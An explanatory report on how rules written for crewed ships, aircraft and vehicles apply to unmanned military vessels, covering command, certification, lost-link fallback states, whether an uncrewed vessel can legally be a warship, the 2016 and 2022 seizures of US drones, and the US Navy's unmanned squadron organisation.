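# Applying the rules of crewed operations to unmanned military systems: command, certification and the limits of autonomy

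## What the rules for crewed forces assume

Unmanned military systems are vessels, aircraft and vehicles that operate with nobody aboard. Armed forces have written few rules specifically for them and mostly extend the rules they already had for crewed ships, aircraft and trucks. Under those rules, a commander answers for each unit, an authority certifies that the unit is fit for use, traffic rules govern its movements, and a person judges when it may use force. The drafters could leave much unsaid because they assumed a crew would be aboard to handle what the rules left out.

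A deployment on 8 October 2026 shows how much the rules for crewed forces left unstated. The carrier strike group of USS Theodore Roosevelt deployed with a medium-sized unmanned surface vessel (USV), the first time the US Navy had sent such a vessel on operations with a carrier group. *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, announced the deployment at an Army conference and that the Navy would not say which vessel it was. It may have been Seahawk, a prototype that had already worked with the same group, according to a press release from its maker, *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (Seapower Magazine, 2026). The release does not establish which vessel sailed in October.

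When an unmanned vessel leaves port, someone must establish who commands it, who certified it, who keeps its lookout and who may order it to fire. For a destroyer, the answers are already settled. The captain commands, engineers and training staff ashore have certified the ship and its crew as fit, sailors on the bridge keep watch, and the captain gives the order to fire under authority from higher command.

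### Four families of rules

Rules on command and responsibility put a particular person in charge. The Defence Maritime Regulator's *DSA03* (2025), a glossary from the safety regulator for British military shipping, defines a commanding officer as a service person in charge of a unit or platform, and an "accountable person" as someone with the power to make executive decisions about safety. Neither definition requires that person to be aboard, and the same glossary counts an unmanned platform as a ship. The law of the sea is stricter about warships, which must have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. While ships had crews, the drafters had little reason to specify where the captain should be, because the captain was already aboard, could smell smoke, could query an admiral's order that made no sense, and was the obvious person to question after a collision.

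Without a crew, the navy has to build a substitute for each of these. The usual substitute is a control room, which Bain (2025) describes in *The UK Naval Authority Glidepath to Certified IMO Degree 4 Autonomy*. Bain is deputy head of the UK Naval Authority, which certifies British military vessels. Current control rooms follow the pattern of those for aviation drones, with up to three seats for a coxswain who steers, an operator for the cargo or mission equipment, and a commander who oversees both.

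Certification is a formal finding by an authority that a system, or a unit and its people, meets a stated standard for a stated use. For crewed systems, it assumed that the crew would make repairs. A crewed ship can use a fairly ordinary pump because someone will hear it labouring and fix it, and the pump's certificate need not mention that person. Civil regulators have been the most open about this assumption. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which covers ships that run partly or wholly without crews. The code does not apply to warships or naval auxiliaries, but its preamble acknowledges that earlier IMO instruments assumed a minimum number of people would be aboard to do the work.

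Much of the Code is in effect a list of that work. For example, an unmanned ship needs one means of detecting a fire and an independent means of confirming it, as well as ways to locate the seat of the fire, put it out and tell whether the extinguishing is succeeding. On a crewed ship, a sailor with a torch and an extinguisher does all of this. The Code treats flooding, stability, anchoring and towing in the same way. It expects remote operators to qualify at least to the existing international standard for seafarers and then to train in remote operation.

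The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) are the traffic rules at sea. Britain applies them to every unmanned craft that it registers as a vessel, under the Defence Maritime Regulator's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024). On a crewed vessel, the crew supplies sight, hearing and judgment. Bain reports that control rooms have needed numerous extra sensors to match what a person perceives from a chair on the bridge. Judgment is harder to specify. A good watchkeeper, for example, sees that a fishing boat's crew are busy with their nets and gives the boat room early, before any rule requires a turn.

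The master's duty to help people in distress also assumes that someone is on deck to throw a line. The Defence Maritime Regulator considers that an operator does not breach this duty merely because an unmanned vessel cannot take people aboard. The operator must still report the casualties and, in some cases, hold the vessel in place as a communications relay for the rescuers. Some unmanned vessels can also carry out rescues. Vincent notes that in the summer of 2026 the US Navy used a Corsair USV to rescue a helicopter's pilot and gunner in the Strait of Hormuz.

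Rules on force set out who may order a weapon to fire, at what, and under which conditions. They assume that someone at the weapon can understand an order, recognise that the target is not what headquarters thought it was, and hold fire. The Navy has not disclosed what the new vessel carries, but Cao argued for it by saying "Imagine having more guns out there", so this assumption matters in practice. Bain treats the law of armed conflict as a limit on how much autonomy is possible in the firing chain, the steps from finding a target to releasing a weapon. US policy has a separate category for weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

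Air forces and armies have the same four families of rules under other names. An aircraft has a captain, a certificate of airworthiness, the rules of the air and rules of engagement. A truck in a convoy has a commander, a roadworthiness inspection and the highway code.

### Remote, supervised and independent operation

How well a rule for crewed operations fits an unmanned vessel depends on what people do now that they are no longer aboard. Under remote control, a person steers the vessel or works its equipment through a data link, usually from a remote operations centre ashore or on another ship. In supervised operation, the machine selects its own actions from moment to moment while a person watches and can step in. In independent operation, the machine selects its own actions and nobody can step in, either because no one is watching or because no signal would get through.

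Regulators at sea more often use a scale of four degrees that IMO drew up when it reviewed its conventions for autonomous ships.

| IMO degree | Who controls the ship | People aboard | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The crew, with some functions automated | Yes, ready to take control | A ship on autopilot with an officer on watch |
| 2 | Operators elsewhere | Yes, able to take over | A naval auxiliary under control from shore, with a standby crew |
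| 3 | Operators elsewhere | None | The remotely controlled boats, more than 50 by June 2025, that Britain has certified |
| 4 | The ship's own operating system | Not part of the definition | A boat that navigates for itself on a sea range clear of other traffic |

The scale combines where the people are with who makes the decisions, which are separate matters. A supervised boat has nobody aboard and its software picks the course, but Bain classes operation under supervision as degree 3, the same as boats that a person steers by hand from a desk.

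A single number for a whole ship also hides differences between its parts, which are subject to different laws and risks. The COLREGs govern navigation. The law of armed conflict governs weapons and keeps their autonomy low. Engines, power supply and damage control mainly need to keep running, and Bain expects them to become highly automated. So one vessel might switch its own cooling pumps and generators with no human involvement (degree 4), follow a route supervised by a coxswain ashore (degree 3), and carry a missile launcher that does nothing until an officer commands it. DNV, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships, already divides its rules for autonomous vessels into navigation, engineering, operations and vessel safety for this reason. The IMO Code likewise distinguishes functions by whether they are autonomous or remotely operated, who or what performs them,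 who supervises, and where those people or systems are, and it allows these arrangements to change from one phase of a voyage to the next.

British regulators also distinguish between a system that is safe to operate and one that people operate safely. "Safe to operate" is a declaration that the platform is safe within its operating envelope, meaning its limits on such things as speed, sea state and area. The Defence Maritime Regulator defines "operate safely" as a judgment by the accountable person about the whole activity in its actual setting, including training, personnel, organisation and logistics. A sound boat with good sensors is safe to operate, but its owners are not operating it safely if they send it through a crowded strait at night under an operator who has never used those sensors.

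On a crewed ship, roughly speaking, engineers certify the hardware and the commander judges the people. Unmanned vessels blur this division. An engineer certifies lookout software as equipment, but the software does a watchkeeper's job, so the engineer is now judging seamanship. The commander relies on tests carried out long before the voyage, where a captain would once have relied on knowing the officer of the watch. Bain acknowledges that the division changes once designers distribute a warship's functions across several places, but does not say what the new division should be.

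### Lost link

An unmanned system is in a lost-link state when it has lost communication with its operators. A crewed ship whose radio fails loses little beyond contact with headquarters, because its captain, lookout and engineer are still aboard. An unmanned ship that loses its link is cut off from the people who do all three jobs.

An unmanned ship that loses its control link may stop, circle, turn for home or carry on. A designer or planner chose that action earlier, for a situation they could only guess at. Even stopping can be dangerous, since a ship lying dead in a busy channel endangers everyone else in it. So even a navy that wants only remote control has to settle in advance what the vessel may do alone and for how long.

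For merchant ships, the IMO Code uses a fallback state, a condition fixed in advance that the ship enters when it can no longer stay within its limits. Designers must define how the ship enters and leaves that state and be able to test both. The state should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback available at any time. If a security incident cuts communications, the ship should stay in its fallback state until secure control returns.

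A cargo ship that loses its communications link can stop and wait. If a warship followed the same rule, an opponent could halt it at will by jamming the link. The more a mission has to continue without the link, the more independently the vessel must operate, and the more its owners have to prove beforehand. The Defence Maritime Regulator therefore expects stronger evidence of safety as a vessel works further from its operator, at higher levels of autonomy, or with little or no communication.

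Losing the link also makes the rules on responsibility harder to apply. IMO requires every ship under the Code to have a human master, aboard or ashore, who is responsible at all times and has the means to intervene when necessary. When the link fails, a master ashore is still responsible but can no longer intervene. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* raises a related objection. The Code in effect expects planners to consider a remote operations centre even for an autonomous ship. Either the ship runs without people, so people are not at the core of its operation, contrary to IMO's claim, or people remain in control and the ship may not be autonomous as the Code defines it. This dilemma is slightly overstated, because a master can be responsible for sending a ship out under known limits without being able to correct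 it every minute. But that differs from the responsibility captains have traditionally borne, and the Code does not explain the difference.

### Three choices for a regulator

When a rule assumes a crew, a regulator can apply it literally, require an equivalent result, or write a new rule.

Applying a rule literally has the advantage that everyone, including other ships nearby, already knows it. Britain, for example, applies the ordinary life-saving equipment provisions of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) to a vessel if its owners can reasonably expect people to be aboard, even people with no part in controlling it. The approach fails where only a physically present person can satisfy the wording, and it can require an empty ship to carry equipment that protects nobody.

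Requiring an equivalent result means asking what the old rule was for. Under what Britain calls the principle of equivalence, an unmanned vessel must meet the rule's intent at least as well as a crewed one would. For the lookout, one of the certification routes that Bain sets out is to show that the system detects objects at least as far away as a human at the vessel's main steering position would. The IMO Code uses much the same standard, the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". Applying this standard requires somebody to measure how well crews actually perform, which regulators had little reason to do while a crew was compulsory. The British version is also awkward because the Defence Maritime Regulator wants evidence that an unmanned vessel will behave predictably, yet defines an autonomous system as one whose course of action may be "optimal but potentially unpredictable".

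New rules make most sense where crewed ships offer no precedent, as with fallback states or the quality of a data link. They can also allow measures that depend on having no crew. Bain mentions filling a vessel with air too low in oxygen to feed a fire, which could not be done with sailors aboard. New rules have no experience behind them, however, so IMO is proceeding slowly. Its Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). Governments will collect evidence from its use before any version becomes mandatory. Under the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a mandatory version is due to be adopted by July 2030 and to enter into force in January 2032. That timetable does not apply to navies, which already have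 unmanned vessels at sea, so in practice they combine the three approaches, sometimes on the same vessel.

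## When a vessel without a crew counts as a warship

A navy that wants to arm an unmanned vessel has to consider whether it is legally a warship. On the usual view of the law of naval warfare, only warships may attack enemy ships, enforce a blockade, or stop and search neutral merchant ships during an armed conflict between states. Lawyers call these powers belligerent rights. Under the accepted definition, in Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the vessel must be a ship belonging to a state's armed forces, bear external marks of its nationality, be commanded by a commissioned officer whose name appears on the service list, and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

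Warship status matters less in peacetime. Sovereign immunity, which protects a state's vessels from search and seizure by other states, covers any vessel that a government uses only for non-commercial service, including supply ships with civilian crews. Ships in general have the right to pass through another state's territorial sea. Warship status may still affect what a state can do after someone attacks its vessel. *From technology to law*, a legal study of sea drones, argues that force against a warship can amount to an armed attack under the UN Charter, which entitles the owner to respond in self-defence. Force against a mere weapon would not in itself amount to an armed attack. The Lowy Institute's *South China Sea's next legal frontier* questions whether a state could invoke self-defence over a ship on which nobody died.

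### Privateers and converted merchant ships

The four tests come from an effort to stop private violence at sea. Until the mid-nineteenth century, governments licensed shipowners, known as privateers, to attack enemy trade, and often had little control over them. The Paris Declaration of 1856 abolished privateering. In *The 2022 Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, Kraska identifies the declaration's first article as the source of the rule that only warships may exercise belligerent rights.

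Despite the ban, a government could still arm a merchant ship and send it out to fight. Hague Convention VII of 1907 therefore set conditions for converting merchant ships into warships. The converted ship had to be under state authority and have external marks, a commissioned commander and a disciplined crew. When UN lawyers drafted a general definition of a warship in the 1950s, they based it on articles 3 and 4 of that convention, according to their 1956 commentary, quoted in Marine Technology News. The definition entered the 1958 Convention on the High Seas and then UNCLOS.

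Each condition in the definition of a warship addressed a concern of the time. Lena Whitehead and Aaron Waldo, two US Navy lawyers, explain in the Lieber Institute's *Vessels of War* (2024) that the marks assured a neutral captain, when ordered to stop, that he was dealing with a state. The officer's commission showed that the state had authorised the act, and military discipline gave the state a line of control over the people aboard. They also argue that the definition was only ever shorthand for ways of meeting these obligations, and that no treaty or clear custom limits attacks on enemy forces to ships that satisfy it. Most manuals disagree, but if Whitehead and Waldo are right, much of the argument over unmanned warships is unnecessary.

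### The four tests applied

Unmanned vessels pass the first test fairly easily. UNCLOS does not define a ship, and other treaties define ships and vessels very broadly. The collision regulations, for instance, cover "every description of watercraft" that people use, or could use, for transport on water. None of these definitions mentions a crew. However, UNCLOS also obliges a state to regulate the manning of ships under its flag and to put each one in the charge of a qualified master. In *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*, Imura, a legal adviser to Japan's Maritime Self-Defense Force, treats manning as part of the wider duty to keep ships safe, which a state can meet with a crew of zero if the operation is safe.

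Some states already act on this view. Britain registered 23 unmanned craft as vessels in 2021 alone, according to Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025) in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*. A Canadian federal court held in 2002 that a submersible could be a vessel with nobody in it. But Fletcher and colleagues compared Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States and found too little common practice worldwide to establish a rule of customary law.

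The requirement for external marks is even simpler to meet. A surface vessel can fly a naval ensign, and Imura suggests painting one on an underwater vehicle, though passing ships could not see it while the vehicle is submerged.

The command test depends on the meaning of "command", which no treaty defines. Ordinary and military definitions refer to giving orders and imposing one's will on events, and do not require the commander to be with the people or equipment commanded. Imura and *From technology to law* therefore agree that an officer ashore can command a vessel under remote control or in supervised operation. They also agree that a vessel outside any human control fails the test under current law, partly because software cannot hold a commission.

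In everyday English, a "manned" ship has people on board, and *From technology to law* treats their physical presence as the decisive difference between a warship and a weapon. Imura emphasizes discipline instead. The drafters wanted to know whether a crew answered to the state, and sailors at a console ashore answer to it as fully as sailors on deck. Even on Imura's reading, the operators must be service personnel, so a control room staffed entirely by contractors would not give a vessel a military crew.

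### The American answer

*The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), a legal manual shared by the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard, repeats the Article 29 definition of a warship and adds that neither the commanding officer nor the crew need be physically on board: "Warships may be remotely commanded, crewed, and operated." The United States has not joined UNCLOS, but it regards most of the convention, including this definition, as customary law.

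The previous edition (U.S. Navy, 2017) did not address remote command and described unmanned surface and underwater craft only as "sovereign immune craft". It listed time-critical strike among the possible missions of underwater vehicles. But it allowed only warships to make offensive attacks in an international armed conflict, and it did not explain how an unmanned craft could qualify as a warship.

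The 2022 edition fills that gap with what amounts to three levels of status.

| Status of an unmanned system | What the US Navy requires | What the US claims for it |
|---|---|---|
| Navy property | Ownership by the Navy | Immunity from foreign jurisdiction, in all cases |
| Ship | A US flag | Navigational rights as well, including innocent passage through a foreign territorial sea |
| Warship, with the prefix USS | A commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, "by remote or other means" | Belligerent rights as well |

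The paragraphs on status do not specify who decides that an unmanned system becomes a warship. *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (Lieber Institute, 2022), by Cynthia Parmley and Raul Pedrozo of the US Naval War College, attributes that power to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer. It adds that an unmanned craft launched from a warship can fight as an extension of that ship without becoming a warship itself.

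The 2022 edition also changes the rule on belligerent rights. The 2017 edition described warships as "the only vessels" that could exercise them. Paragraph 2.2.1.1 of the new edition lets states use manned or unmanned warships for this purpose and requires military commanders and personnel to direct and execute belligerent acts "from any platform, manned or unmanned and however classified". Parmley and Pedrozo cite this paragraph in support of the old rule that only warships may fight. Its wording fits at least as well with Whitehead and Waldo's view that the law constrains the people who use force, whatever they launch it from.

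The March 2022 edition of the Commander's Handbook still appears to be current. *Annotated supplement to the Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (Kraska, Pedrozo and Schmitt, 2024) is a commentary, not a replacement.

Few other governments have gone as far in public. Australia classifies its remote and autonomous systems as "naval vessels", a broader term than warship. Ukraine usually describes the MAGURA boats it has used to sink Russian warships as naval drones or weapons, and *From technology to law* found no public evidence that it has registered the boats as ships.

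The strongest outside support for the American position is the Newport Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare by experts from several countries. According to Defense One (2023), its first edition recognises that states may commission unmanned warships with immunity, navigational rights and the right to carry out strikes. But the Naval War College publishes the manual, the college's Stockton Center led the revision of the Handbook, and Pedrozo worked on both, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other states accept. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* reports "considerable opposition" to counting certain unmanned systems as warships when a different group of experts began updating the San Remo Manual, an older restatement.

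### The seizures of 2016 and 2022

In December 2016 the Chinese navy took a US underwater glider, a small unmanned vehicle, near the survey ship USNS Bowditch in the South China Sea. The Pentagon called the glider "a sovereign immune vessel of the United States" and demanded its immediate return. According to an essay from the U.S. Naval Institute, China's defence ministry called it a "device" and said the navy had removed it to protect shipping and people. China later gave it back.

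Iran used a similar justification in 2022. On 29 August, the US Fifth Fleet saw an Iranian Revolutionary Guard support ship, Shahid Baziar, towing a Saildrone Explorer USV in the Persian Gulf. US Naval Forces Central Command's *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Capture Unmanned Vessel in Arabian Gulf* (2022) reports that the patrol ship USS Thunderbolt and a helicopter responded. The Iranians let the USV go. According to the Washington Institute's summary, Iran said that the Saildrone had lost its navigation link and drifted into a busy shipping lane, and that the Guards released it after briefing the Americans on safety.

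Two days later the Iranian frigate Jamaran lifted two more Saildrones out of the Red Sea. They were unarmed, taking unclassified photographs, and at least four nautical miles from the nearest traffic lane, according to the U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022). Two US warships shadowed the frigate and asked for the Saildrones back. The War Zone's *Iran Briefly Seized Two U.S. Navy Unmanned Sailboats In The Red Sea* (2022) cites an unnamed US official who told a Reuters correspondent that the Iranian crew first covered the Saildrones with tarpaulins and denied having any US property. The Iranians returned them after about 18 hours, with cameras missing.

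Iran said that its navy had found the boats "abandoned" and had acted to prevent accidents and possible terrorist incidents. According to The Maritime Executive's *Iran Seizes and Later Releases Two U.S. Navy Unmanned Surface Vessels*, it also said that the frigate had repeatedly warned the Americans to redirect them. These claims are hard to reconcile, because radioing the boats' owner to redirect them implies that they were not abandoned. On 4 September Iran's chief of staff threatened to take the same action against any foreign unmanned vessel in the path of Iranian ships, according to Crisis Group.

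None of these craft was a warship, but the American case did not depend on that status. In the US view, state property is immune whatever its class, and even a sunken naval vessel belongs to its state until that state formally gives up title. The same would apply to a drifting Saildrone. The U.S. Naval Institute essay argues that such seizures exploit a real weakness, because a vessel with no lookout aboard breaks the collision regulations. That point is disputed, but even a breach would not justify taking the vessel. Under the Handbook, a warship that ignores a coastal state's lawful traffic rules risks a diplomatic complaint or an order to leave the territorial sea. These incidents took place outside any state's territorial sea.

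China and Iran may not accept that unmanned craft are ships or vessels. Fletcher and colleagues point out that a government taking this view can argue that UNCLOS does not protect such craft. Seizing a crewed vessel also means confronting sailors who can identify themselves, refuse a boarding party and defend the ship, whereas Jamaran's crew only had to lift two unmanned boats out of the water.

### A civilian master and a stop button

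Late in 2023 four prototype unmanned ships of the US Navy, Ranger, Mariner, Sea Hunter and Sea Hawk, spent several months in the western Pacific. Operators controlled them from a centre at Port Hueneme in California and from another Navy ship. Ranger and Mariner also had civilian crews, with orders to observe and "not interfere unless absolutely necessary". Each bridge had a civilian master mariner, licensed to captain a merchant ship of any size. News reports described a large red button that would stop the ship and give the person aboard manual control within seconds.

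Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024), in *The Warship's Remote Operator*, ask who the captain is in this arrangement. Both are US Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity. The answer matters because a military vessel with a civilian master is normally an auxiliary, like the Navy's supply ships. It has sovereign immunity but, on the traditional view, may not attack. To use it in combat, the Navy would first have to commission it and replace the civilian with a naval officer. The button lets the civilian take control of the ship from the officer ashore at any moment, which weakens the argument that the officer is already in command and directs any fighting.

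They argue that Article 29's command and crew requirements exist to make a state answerable for what its warships do, and to let others recognise those ships and know what they may lawfully do. On this reading, the crew need not be physically on board. A remote operator who bears responsibility for the vessel under a state's authority can be its master, and she keeps that responsibility even if a civilian or a button comes between her and the ship. The law applies to the people who chose to build the ship, set its limits and launch it.

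This is a persuasive argument that command can be remote, but it is less helpful for deciding whether Ranger and Mariner are warships. A state is responsible for its auxiliaries as well as its warships, so state responsibility alone is not enough to distinguish a warship from an auxiliary. It also does not settle which of two people is in command when both have some control.

A better guide is whether the officer or the civilian can lawfully overrule the other. The Handbook allows civilians to form part of a warship's crew. If the officer's orders bind the civilian, and the button is only for preventing accidents, the civilian looks like a crew member with a safety job. If the civilian has the authority to refuse the officer's course, the civilian is a master in the traditional sense and the vessel is probably an auxiliary. The reported orders leave this open, because the person on the bridge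 decides when interference has become "absolutely necessary".

For Whitehead and Waldo, the answer would matter little. In their example, the civilian master and crew of an auxiliary transport a missile in a container on deck, and the attack is lawful as long as military personnel control the launch and the ship is properly marked as in state service. The second edition of the Newport Manual is more cautious. It allows auxiliaries to supply sensor or weather information for an attack if they do not take part in commanding or controlling it, as James Kraska explains in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025).

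### Whether the remote reading is strained

Many lawyers doubt that the wording of Article 29 covers vessels without a crew. *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017) judged it unlikely that unmanned systems could be warships, even if they qualified as ships. *From technology to law* accepts that a warship's commander can be remote, but not its crew, and warns that a looser reading would let powerful navies classify their vessels as they please.

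The ordinary meaning of "manned" supports the objection, and ordinary meaning carries considerable weight in treaty interpretation. But Article 29 does not specify where either the crew or the officer must be, so it is hard to see why the officer may work ashore but the crew may not. *From technology to law* also accepts that a sea drone could qualify if the only people aboard were there to operate its guns. Two gunners aboard would then make a boat a warship, while a full naval watch controlling it from ashore would not, which does little to serve the purpose of the rule.

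If an armed unmanned vessel is not a warship, the main alternative is to treat it as a weapon, like a torpedo or a naval mine. The state would still have the right to use it, but the vessel would have no right of passage of its own. *From technology to law* proposes borrowing from Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. An unmanned vessel would likewise have to disarm itself within an hour of losing its link. This would be new law, and it would heavily restrict a navy that expects an enemy to jam its communications.

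The weapon category suits some craft well. The Newport Manual puts the explosive boats that Russia and Ukraine steer into their targets in this category. *From technology to law* correctly objects that Article 29 doesn't mention explosives or expendability. But a navy that builds a boat to destroy itself on impact uses it much like a torpedo, and has little reason to claim a right of passage for it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a patrol vessel that makes port calls and comes home for repairs.

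Others would abandon the existing categories. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, describe autonomous armed vessels as a distinct hybrid whose status states do not agree on. RSIS's *The Unresolved Legal Status of Maritime Drones* finds that such craft fit neither the ship nor the weapon category well. Some commentators also fear that duties written for ships, such as showing the right lights, will lead designers to build craft that do not count as vessels. Cheema and Sarandinaki answer that every state has an interest in keeping these vessels inside a framework that already fixes responsibility. They have a point, since a new category would need wide agreement and navies are already sending the vessels to sea.

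Even if an unmanned vessel legally counts as a warship, it cannot exercise every power of a crewed one in practice. It may have the legal right to visit and search a merchant ship, but it has no boarding party to carry out the search.

### Command when nobody can intervene

When a vessel operating at IMO degree 4 loses its link, no officer can correct its decisions. Some lawyers think such a vessel can still be under command. In *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms*, Liivoja and Massingham find the wording, context and purpose of the command requirement inconclusive, so they turn to its drafting history and state practice. They conclude that a commander need not oversee every decision, and that the test is whether the system fulfils the commander's intent. The second edition of the Newport Manual likewise says that a vessel operating "independently of human decision-making"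 may still have a commander and a crew elsewhere. Cheema and Sarandinaki hold that the master of an autonomous ship is whoever the state appoints, and that this person accepts the risk much as a captain answers for a ship that runs aground.

Imura disagrees. Commanders have to be aware of the operations under their command, and the law traditionally holds them responsible for wrongdoing that they could reasonably have foreseen and failed to prevent. But an officer may be unable to foresee what a learning system will do. It is also unclear whether responsibility should fall on the officer who sent the vessel out, the senior commander who assigned it, or whoever approved its design. A detailed log would help investigators but would not establish which of these people was in command.

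The intent test seems too loose on its own. A torpedo that hits its target fulfils the intent of the officer who fired it, but nobody would say that the officer commands the torpedo as a captain commands a ship. The comparison with a captain whose ship runs aground is also weaker than it looks, because a captain who was asleep had left a trained officer on watch, under military discipline, who could have woken him.

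Command is better judged by the standing arrangement for controlling a vessel than by whether its radio is working, since it would be strange for a warship to lose its status every time the link failed. A vessel can remain under command through a lost link if its assigned officer sets its limits, follows its progress and expects to regain contact. One that a navy releases with no means of recalling it is much closer to a mine or torpedo, however large it is.

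The crew requirement is harder to meet, because people ashore who have nothing to do once the vessel sails are a crew in name only. The US Handbook leaves some room for such vessels with the phrase "by remote or other means", which it does not explain. Its definition of a military aircraft explicitly covers aircraft "controlled, manned, or preprogrammed" by a disciplined crew, but the Navy has not put "preprogrammed" into its definition of a warship.

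## Who commands the US Navy's unmanned ships

The US Navy's legal manual lets an officer command a warship remotely. It does not specify which officer that should be, how many vessels one officer can oversee, or who takes over if that officer is killed. So far the Navy has dealt with these questions mainly by fitting unmanned vessels into its existing organisation for destroyers and frigates.

Rebecca Gassler, then the Navy's chief buyer of robotic systems, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, then its director of surface warfare, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 21 April. In their testimony, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Gassler and Trinque, 2026), they promised to look after unmanned forces through "the same standard model that guides the rest of our Navy", which they described as a cycle of maintenance, training, certification, deployment and sustainment.

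### The readiness cycle

A crewed ship begins the cycle in maintenance, often in a shipyard, while some sailors leave for other jobs and new ones arrive. The crew then trains, first in basics such as firefighting and navigation, and finally in exercises with the rest of its group. Assessors from outside the ship watch the crew at work and certify it for each kind of mission, and a senior commander certifies the whole group to deploy. During sustainment, which follows the deployment, the crew stays trained and keeps the equipment working so that the ship can sail again at short notice.

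Gassler and Trinque did not explain what each step involves when nobody is aboard. Maintenance is the easiest to work out. The maker of Seahawk, the prototype that may have sailed with the Theodore Roosevelt, designed its systems to run for months without maintenance or a crew, according to a company executive quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026). If the design works, most repairs will be done in port, and the inspection before departure will have to catch faults that a crew would have fixed on the way. The Navy also assumes that its new medium vessels will serve for only five years, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), so it may replace worn-out vessels instead of overhauling them as it would a destroyer.

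Operators of an unmanned ship can train without the vessel, using a simulator while the hull is under repair, and one team can learn to handle several hulls. But a crew in training also gets to know its own ship, including which pump sticks and how the hull behaves in a following sea, and operators ashore can learn this only from sensor readings. Some of the training also becomes software work, since an update can change how the vessel keeps its lookout.

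Unmanned vessels are harder to certify than crewed ones. Assessors can certify a destroyer and its crew together because the two stay together. With an unmanned vessel, the Navy can change the hull, software version, control station or operators separately, so a successful test of one combination gives only limited assurance about another. The Navy would have to decide which changes are large enough to require a new test. In the U.S. Navy's *C-NOte #4* (2026), a January message to the fleet, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, made the ability to "integrate and certify" mixed crewed and unmanned forces central to his plans, but the message contains no standard for doing so.

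Deployment may involve moving the vessel while most of its people stay at home. Gassler and Trinque also wrote of deploying unmanned systems "from storage to effect", which has no real equivalent for a crewed warship. The Navy could keep boats in a warehouse for a year and ship them out in a crisis, but their operators would lose their skills unless they practised with other boats in the meantime. The Navy therefore has to keep its people and its boats ready on separate schedules.

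Contractors complicate the model further. Besides buying vessels, the Navy is considering arrangements in which a company operates vessels that the government owns, or both owns and operates them. Gassler told the hearing that in roughly the previous two months the Navy had extended one contract under which a company owns and operates a vessel, and had awarded two contracts for companies to support government-owned vessels. The contracts supported operations against Iran and in the waters around Latin America. At the same hearing, Trinque said that unmanned vessels "require trained professional sailors". The two statements are compatible if contractors run unarmed surveillance craft and sailors run the rest, but neither witness made that distinction, which matters because a warship needs a military crew.

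### From the type commander to the operator

Trinque described the upper part of the chain of command. Commander, Naval Surface Forces, is at the top, and is the "type commander" who supplies the fleet with trained crews and working ships of one type. Surface Development Group One directly commands the unmanned squadrons, which are the tactical units. Public announcements, including *Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 Holds Assumption of Command Ceremony* (Davidson, 2026) and the earlier *USVRON-1 earns second consecutive Unit Tactics Award* (Davidson, 2026), give the names and the levels below.

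| Level | Who leads it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Surface Development Group One | A captain (Garrett Miller in January 2026) | Oversees the squadrons and brings unmanned vessels into fleet use |
| Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 1, Port Hueneme, California | A commander (Timothy Boston) | Introduces and deploys medium vessels, with 145 sailors |
| Division 12 of that squadron | A lieutenant (Cyrus Eradi, from 29 May 2026) | Operates vessels and develops tactics for them |
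| Operators | Sailors trained for the work | Supervise or steer the vessels |

The division is the important step in this chain because its commander is responsible for several vessels. Lieutenant Commander Chris Rodman, the first to command Division 12, led a team that operated both Ranger and Sea Hunter, according to *Commander of Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 concludes early command tour* (Davidson, 2026). The team also supported sea trials of Defiant, a prototype built with no provision for a crew.

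How many divisions the Navy formed in 2026 is not entirely clear. In January, Miller announced that three would form in San Diego the following week (Zita Ballinger Fletcher, Military Times, 2026). Yet a Navy photograph shows Divisions 12 and 13 training in San Diego Bay in May 2025, and by April 2026 Rodman had already finished a tour in command. Miller may have meant three additional divisions, or a change in the status of existing ones.

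The posts are "early commands", which the Navy gives to officers who have completed their first jobs at sea. Eradi had been fire control officer of a destroyer, USS Rafael Peralta. The captain of such a destroyer is normally a commander, two ranks above a lieutenant, with many more years of service. The Navy can risk giving a junior officer command partly because a mistake is less likely to kill the officer's own sailors, although it could still kill people aboard other ships. The division commanders' duties also include inventing the tactics and procedures for their vessels.

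Early command is part of a new career path, Surface Warfare Officer – Unmanned, which is meant to let officers specialise in robotic systems. In 2024 the Navy also created a separate enlisted occupation, or "rating", called robotics warfare specialist. Without such a path, a sailor might spend two years learning to supervise unmanned vessels and then return to a conventional ship where that skill had little value.

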